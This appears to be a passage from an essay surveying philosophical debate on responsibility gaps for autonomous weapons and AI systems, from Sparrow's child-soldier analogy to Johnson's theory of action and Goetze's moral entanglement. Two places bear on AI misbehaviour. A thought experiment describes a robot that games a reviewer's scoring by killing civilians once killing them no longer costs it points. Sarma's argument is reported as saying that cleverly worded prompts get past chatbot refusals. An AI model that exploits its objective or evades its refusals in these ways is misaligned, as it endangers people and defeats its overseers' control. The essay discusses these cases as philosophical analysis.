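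Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers. A child can decide to shoot someone, so the adults in command do not fully control the child's actions, but a child does not fully understand what killing means. He expected robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future, too autonomous for others to answer for them but not autonomous enough to answer for themselves. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he predicted that armies would drop this requirement as combat became too fast for human decisions and enemies learned to jam the communication links.

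Matthias saw the gap as something society would have to deal with, but Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong. His reason was that *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that concerns how to fight, requires that someone can be responsible for each death. He argued that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allowed for occasional accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

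Sparrow's claim about punishment is the most direct challenge to Bechtel's conclusion, although he does not mention Bechtel. He grants that the robot has reasons, and internal states that work like beliefs and desires, but still denies that it can be responsible. If he is right, showing that a computer has intentional states is not enough to show that it can be responsible.

But people can blame someone, such as a friend who breaks a promise, without thinking that anyone should punish them. Sparrow's argument may show that a robot cannot be responsible in the way that a war crimes trial requires, but it does not rule out milder kinds of blame, such as the disapproval that Altehenger and colleagues defend.

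### Whether a just war needs someone to blame

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, rejected both the comparison with child soldiers and the premise about just war. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and Simpson and Müller think it obvious that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, such as letting a learner drive a car alone, and that commanders who use robots that are nearly but not fully competent would be negligent in the same way.

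Simpson and Müller also argued that some deaths can be nobody's fault without anyone having acted wrongly. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain conditions. If it collapses after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. A weapon's tolerance level would specify how reliably it must avoid killing civilians. If the weapon met that standard and still killed some, nobody might be to blame.

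Whether this is acceptable depends on the risk to civilians on the other side. Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The civilians' risk of unjust death from an army that includes robots must be lower than their risk from an army made up only of people, and it must be as low as technologically feasible.

Someone might object that robots take all the risk away from one side's soldiers while the other side's civilians still face some. To answer this, Simpson and Müller compare ways of reducing a danger. Suppose that 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are likely. One policy, which they take from the philosopher James Lenman, lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. The expected number of deaths is

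19,000,000 × 1/19,000,000 + 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 + 10 = 11.

This saves many lives, but it is unfair to the million people whose risk goes up. Another policy removes the risk for 10 million people and lowers it to 1 in a million for the other 10 million. The expected number of deaths is 10, and although some people gain more than others, everyone is safer. Simpson and Müller think robots would be like this second policy as long as r₂ is lower than r₁.

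That is a good argument for allowing some autonomous weapons, but it does not fully answer Sparrow. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, pointed out that an army could also make civilians safer by training its soldiers better. If one of those soldiers committed a war crime, the lower average risk would not settle whether he deserved blame. The bridge is a good model for a weapon that malfunctions, but the weapon in Sparrow's case attacks deliberately.

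The comparison with Kony does not help much either. Kony armed children for unjust killing, and the learner's careless teacher ignored an obvious danger. A commander with good evidence that a robot is safer for civilians than human soldiers are has done neither. So if the weapon meets Simpson and Müller's own conditions, the commander may well be blameless for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers.

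### Punishing a machine

*Punishing Robots* accepts Sparrow's view of designers and commanders but argues that it matters little whether a robot can suffer. People punish offenders to deter crime, to reform them, to stop them from reoffending, and to make them suffer as they deserve. An army can stop a robot by switching it off and reform it by reprogramming it.

Deterrence is harder, but the paper suggests a way to achieve it without pain. Suppose a robot's aim is for a human reviewer to declare its mission a success. Its orders are to clear a house of armed opponents, and if it kills anyone unarmed, the reviewer is 90 percent likely to declare the mission a failure. The robot will then kill an unarmed person only if its chance of success would otherwise fall below 10 percent.

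Retribution is the only purpose of punishment that a robot's inability to suffer rules out, and *Punishing Robots* argues that this loss is small compared with the lives robotic weapons might save. States have given up retribution for less certain benefits, as the Allies did when they granted immunity to Emperor Hirohito of Japan.

The proposal has practical problems, some of which the paper acknowledges. A robot with permission to kill up to three civilians might clear three rooms of a house without killing anyone and then throw grenades into the fourth. The paper proposes that people supervise the robot and change its orders during the mission. This seems sensible as a way of controlling the robot, but it does not show that the robot deserves blame. It also gives the commander more control, which makes the commander easier to blame.

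Cogley argued that robots themselves could deserve blame. A robot that works among people would have to learn from their criticism, so he thought engineers should give it "machine guilt", a painless state that represents that the robot has done wrong and how seriously, and that leads it to change its view of what it may do. People blame wrongdoers partly to mark an act as wrong and partly to get them to acknowledge it. Cogley argued that a robot with machine guilt could respond to blame in the right way and would therefore deserve it, at least in the kind of work it was trained to do.

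He conceded that punishment in the strict sense has to harm someone. But we hurt human offenders partly because painful guilt teaches them to behave better, and it is better if a robot can learn the same lesson without pain.

Machine guilt would be something like the regret that Snapper thought computers lacked. But changing after a mistake is not enough for guilt, since Menace, the matchbox machine, also changes after a loss. Cogley's robot would have to represent its act as wrong. He suggested training it on battlefield recordings that people had scored for how morally acceptable each action was. A robot could learn to predict those scores without understanding why it is wrong to kill prisoners. Without that understanding, it would still lack one of the main capacities that Hart thought responsibility required.

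People might blame such robots whether or not the robots deserved it. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told people they had found too few items to win. Afterwards, 65 percent of them held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so these people were blaming a robot that had made no decision.

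### Doubts about the gap

Many philosophers now doubt that there is a responsibility gap, or that it matters. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, allowed that gaps are possible but complained that nobody had explained when they occur. An engineer who deploys a self-driving vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is clearly to blame if it injures someone, however unpredictable the vehicle is. Gaps can therefore arise only when people have been careful. But careful people are usually blameless when an ordinary machine goes wrong too, so Königs asked what difference autonomy makes.

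Sparrow's case suggests an answer. The gap arises because the autonomous weapon replaces a pilot who would have been guilty of bombing the surrendering soldiers, not because its autonomy excuses a commander who would otherwise be guilty. This kind of gap can exist even if everyone involved was careful, but only if the machine makes the sort of decisions people make.

Königs also argued that gaps would not be a serious problem if they did occur. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thought some would be welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will fail one of them whatever she does. Letting a machine choose could spare her some of the burden of that choice, if people accept that nobody is fully responsible for it.

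In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denied that the gap exists. In Danaher's summary of the argument, either people can trace responsibility to a human being and there is no gap, or they cannot and it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible. The second half more or less concedes Matthias's point that nobody could fairly be held responsible in such cases. Tigard also suggested that people could respond by taking steps against designers or users, or by trying to improve the technology. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that fixing a faulty network does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products.

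In *Find the Gap* (2024), Vallor and Vierkant questioned Matthias's first premise. They argued that people often act without full knowledge or control and still hold one another responsible, so a lack of either does not by itself create a responsibility gap. They are right about everyday life, but Matthias required only *enough* control, and a programmer may have almost none over what a machine learns years later.

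Kiener (2025) argued in *AI and Responsibility* that there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He meant answerability, or owing others an explanation of one's conduct, which does not require fault. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has done nothing wrong runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of him to shrug and drive off, and Kiener thinks he owes the parents an explanation because he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it. If a self-driving lorry killed the child, its engineers, testers and users might all meet the same two conditions.

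This would give relatives of the soldiers killed in Sparrow's example people to question, which was part of what he wanted for them. Those people could explain why they had built or used the weapon, but perhaps not why it attacked. Answerability is also weaker than moral responsibility, so Kiener's view could be true even if nobody is to blame.

In *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Constantinescu (2025) still finds a gap when avatars use language models to speak and act for a particular person. The avatar can do things that its owner could not, such as giving a lecture in another language, but only because the owner gives up control over exactly how it does them. Constantinescu calls the result a proxy gap. She thinks the owner can still be responsible under conditions that include understanding the technology and being able to veto what the avatar does.

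Christian List's proposal is the closest to Bechtel's. According to Danaher, List argued that some AI systems resemble group agents, such as companies, and that people could hold the systems themselves morally and legally responsible. The comparison weakens Sparrow's claim that only something that can suffer can be responsible, because courts fine companies even though companies have no feelings of their own. But a company has money to pay the fine, and managers and shareholders who mind losing it.

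## Responsibility stays with people: Deborah Johnson

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, argued that a machine cannot be responsible for anything on its own. In *Computer systems* (2006), she argued that a computer can never be a moral agent by itself, but she called it a moral entity, something that belongs to the moral world because of what it is and does. She disagreed both with those who treat computers as moral agents and with those who think morality applies only to the people using them.

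Floridi and Sanders had separated moral agency from responsibility. Johnson kept the traditional view that moral agents are responsible for what they do voluntarily and intentionally.

### Five conditions for an action

Johnson took her test from the philosophy of action. On the standard account, which she had set out earlier with Thomas Powers, behaviour counts as an action open to moral judgement if it meets five conditions:

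1. There is an agent with an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states. These are mental states, and one of them must be an intending to act.
2. There is an outward event, as when the agent moves its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event, which is rationally directed at some state of the world.
4. The outward behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, meaning someone or something that the action can harm or help.

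Johnson thought that computers easily meet the last four. For example, a change inside a computer can produce a signal that switches off a life-support machine and kills someone.

Johnson argued that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. Even if people chose to call a computer's internal states mental, she argued, the computer would still lack an "intending to act", because that arises from an agent's freedom. She imagined two men, John and Jack, who both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun. John shoots her and Jack does not. Since their beliefs and desires are the same, Johnson attributed the difference to John's intending to act, which he formed freely.

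So for Johnson, as for Sparrow, showing that a computer has beliefs would not be enough.

### "Can never be" or "not known to be"?

Johnson admitted that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious" but thought morality would make no sense without it. Some writers had suggested that neural networks and other machines might be free too, because their behaviour is not fully determined. Johnson answered that "we have no way of knowing" whether a machine's indeterminism resembles a person's in the way that matters morally.

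This answer supports only the conclusion that nobody knows computers to be moral agents, yet Johnson concluded that they "can never be" independent moral agents. If we cannot tell whether computers are like people in this respect, we cannot say that they must differ. Jack cannot inspect John's freedom either, but he can at least assume that John is like himself, since both are human. This is a good reason to be more doubtful about computers, but it does not prove that they can never be independent moral agents.

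Another reason she gave for saying "never" was that computers will always be products of human decisions, however independently they behave. But parents also decide to have children and shape how they turn out, and the children still become moral agents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing calls freedom one of the most contested conditions for responsibility, and finds no definitive argument for or against responsible machines in the future. Many philosophers think people can be free even if everything they do has prior causes. On that view, a machine's freedom depends mainly on whether it can respond to reasons, and little on whether prior causes determine its behavior.

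Powers, Johnson's co-author, reached the opposite conclusion from much the same theory of action. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), he counted anything as a moral agent if it acts for its own reasons to harm or benefit a moral patient. He assumed that whatever made humans moral agents is entirely physical, so no ability is in principle beyond a computer.

The difficult part is explaining what makes a reason the computer's own. Like Searle, Powers accepted that the words on a screen get their meaning from people, and he called this external intentionality. But he thought a computer could also have internal intentional states that cause its behaviour. In his example, a computer represents where a man named Jones is and that Jones is to be killed, and these states lead it to kill him. If an electrical surge had caused the same behaviour, the computer would not have acted as an agent.

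Powers said he could think of no evidence that a computer's internal states are *not* meaningful to it, and pointed out that people have direct access only to their own reasons. This is Johnson's mistake in reverse, because a lack of evidence against something does not show that it is true. But Powers was arguing only that computers could be moral agents, and he gave good grounds for thinking the standard account allows this. He said little about freedom, so Johnson could still object that Powers's computer never really intends anything.

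Powers also thought that a computer could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, so people could judge what it did without having any duties to it. Sparrow, by contrast, had argued that nothing can be responsible unless it can suffer.

### The landmine and the worm

Johnson also argued that artifacts such as computers have intentionality, by which she meant that their designers have "poised" them to respond to input in certain ways. Her reason was that although a running program behaves as it must, just as a falling rock does, people designed the program to behave that way and could have designed it differently. A search engine turns typed words into a list of results because its designers built it to, even though they did not specify every list. The user activates this intentionality by typing, and Johnson held that designer, artifact and user have acted together when something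 happens as a result.

Johnson began with a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle. Many years later, a child steps on it and dies. Nobody is controlling the mine when it explodes, and neither its designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child. But their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off under a child's weight. She thought it was a mistake to call the mine autonomous, as if it had nothing to do with the people who designed and buried it.

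Her other example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one. It learns which technique works best on which kind of machine, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it operates. Johnson argued that this changes nothing important, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to. Both the designer who made it and the user who launched it are part of what it does.

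Bechtel and Johnson both ascribed intentionality to computers but drew opposite conclusions from it. Bechtel argued that a computer's intentional states could make it responsible for its own decisions, whereas Johnson traced a computer's intentionality to the people who put it there and the people who use it. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "intentionality". Bechtel seems to have had in mind something like beliefs, while Johnson used the word so broadly that it applies even to a landmine. Her account therefore does not rule out Bechtel's kind of intentionality.

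Johnson's answer to the responsibility gap follows from the worm example. She argues that designers and users who cannot foresee what a program will do are still part of the action. They are "engaging in risky behavior" and should be careful about what they release.

This works well for her own example, since someone who launches a program to break into other people's computers is already doing wrong. A real case that Friedman described in 1990 is harder. A programmer released a worm on the internet as an experiment and lost control of it when it copied itself much faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, and Friedman asked whether the programmer had been negligent if nobody could have anticipated this. That excuse would not work today, because what worms do is now well known.

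Taking a risk is also not always wrong, and Matthias's cancer program is an example. Johnson shows that people are involved in whatever such a machine does, and that their conduct can be judged morally. But sometimes they will have done nothing wrong, and then there may still be nobody to blame.

### Hiding human choices

Johnson also criticised Floridi and Sanders's use of levels of abstraction. She thought some levels are irrelevant to whether a computer is a moral agent, because they leave out its designers, its users and the social practices it belongs to. But a court leaves out similar things when it sets aside a human defendant's upbringing and employer and judges what he did. Leaving other people out is a mistake only if the defendant cannot answer for himself, and the dispute is about whether a machine could answer for itself.

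Johnson also had a practical worry that if people call computers independent agents, they may stop looking at the human choices behind them. They may come to believe that technology develops by a logic of its own, and give up trying to change it. This is a good reason to be careful about how we describe machines, but it does not settle whether any of them could be responsible. Bechtel's view might avoid this danger, since he insisted that people remain responsible for preparing the machine.

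Blaming a person can also hide the decisions of designers and managers. Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an accident often falls on the nearest operator, such as a pilot, who had little control over the system. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

An experiment in three countries suggests that people do shift some responsibility onto machines. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. Participants read a version of Sparrow's war crime in which a general had sent the aircraft to attack a factory. For some, the pilot was an experienced human called Woods; for others, it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".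 They rated how wrong the act was, and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on a seven-point scale.

Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but held the general more responsible for sending the AI. The table gives these differences in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.8 is conventionally a large effect.

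| Country | Participants | AI pilot less responsible than human pilot | General more responsible when the pilot is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The AI pilot's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. The combined rating for pilot and general did not differ significantly between the two versions. Participants divided about the same amount of responsibility between the general and the machine, so they did not see a responsibility gap.

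This partly supports Johnson's worry, because participants blamed the general who sent the AI less than they blamed the human pilot for the same crime. But they blamed him more than they blamed the general who sent a human, so they had not overlooked the person behind the machine. Kneer and Christen tested only one story, always asked the questions in the same order, and sampled three rich democracies. Describing EMEX2 as able to make its own decisions may also have encouraged people to blame it.

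The results show how people assign responsibility, but not whether they are right to do so. Kneer and Christen think it is a mistake to hold the AI responsible. They also write that nobody defends the view that robots *should* be blamed, but Cogley defends blaming some robots, and Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems deserve a mild form of blame.

### Optimisation and norms

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot respond to norms at all. The argument concerns how developers train them with human feedback. People rank a chatbot's answers, a reward model learns from these rankings to give each answer a single score, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers.

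According to Sarma, a system can respond to norms only if it treats some limits as absolute, so that no benefit can outweigh them, and can stop when it is about to cross one. A system that maximises a single score can do neither. If accuracy is worth 100 points, it will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. A chatbot refuses a dangerous request only because refusing scores highest, which Sarma says is why a cleverly worded prompt can get around the refusal.

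Sarma's argument is more specific than Johnson's appeal to freedom, but it confuses how a system was trained with how it works afterwards. A trained chatbot does not normally calculate a reward each time it answers. Training leaves it with tendencies, some of which might work as firm limits. Sarma makes a similar point to explain why humans can follow norms. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but the mental mechanisms it produced do not aim at reproductive success in every decision. Sarma needs a better reason why training could not produce such a mechanism in a machine. The argument also does not rule out a different kind of AI system that could respond to norms, so it does not support Johnson's "never".

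Sarma concludes that the responsibility gap is a "mirage", because responsibility that machines cannot bear must rest with designers, companies and users. That does not follow, because ruling out blame for the machine does not give people more control over it.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that there may be nobody to blame and asks what designers still owe people. Suppose a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologise, help clean up and make sure the cousin is all right. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had not understood what being a parent involves.

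Goetze explains this with what he calls moral entanglement. Someone is morally entangled with another person, an animal or a machine when it is unclear where their own agency ends and the other's behaviour begins. Entanglement gives them reason to take on some of the duties they would have if they were at fault.

Goetze uses Johnson's account of intentionality to apply the idea to computers. Even when a system learns for itself, its developers choose the training data, decide what to reward and judge when training is finished. If a military drone kills a child, its developers may owe the family an apology, an explanation and some form of compensation. They should also change the system, or perhaps stop working on such weapons. These duties go beyond Kiener's answerability, which is mainly a duty to explain. Goetze's view is also compatible with Bechtel's comparison of designers with the parents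 of adult children, because parents who are not to blame for a grown child's crime may still feel they should do something for the victim.

Goetze distinguishes this from strict liability, under which the law can make farmers pay for damage their animals cause even if the farmers did nothing wrong. Legal liability was also the issue when eight US states sued OpenAI, not its chatbot, in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

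A weakness of Goetze's account is that the duty's strength depends on how important the connection is to a person's identity. If two engineers built the same system, the one who is proud of her work would owe a victim more than the one who cares only about the salary. It seems fairer to base the duty on how much each contributed and what each can do to help.
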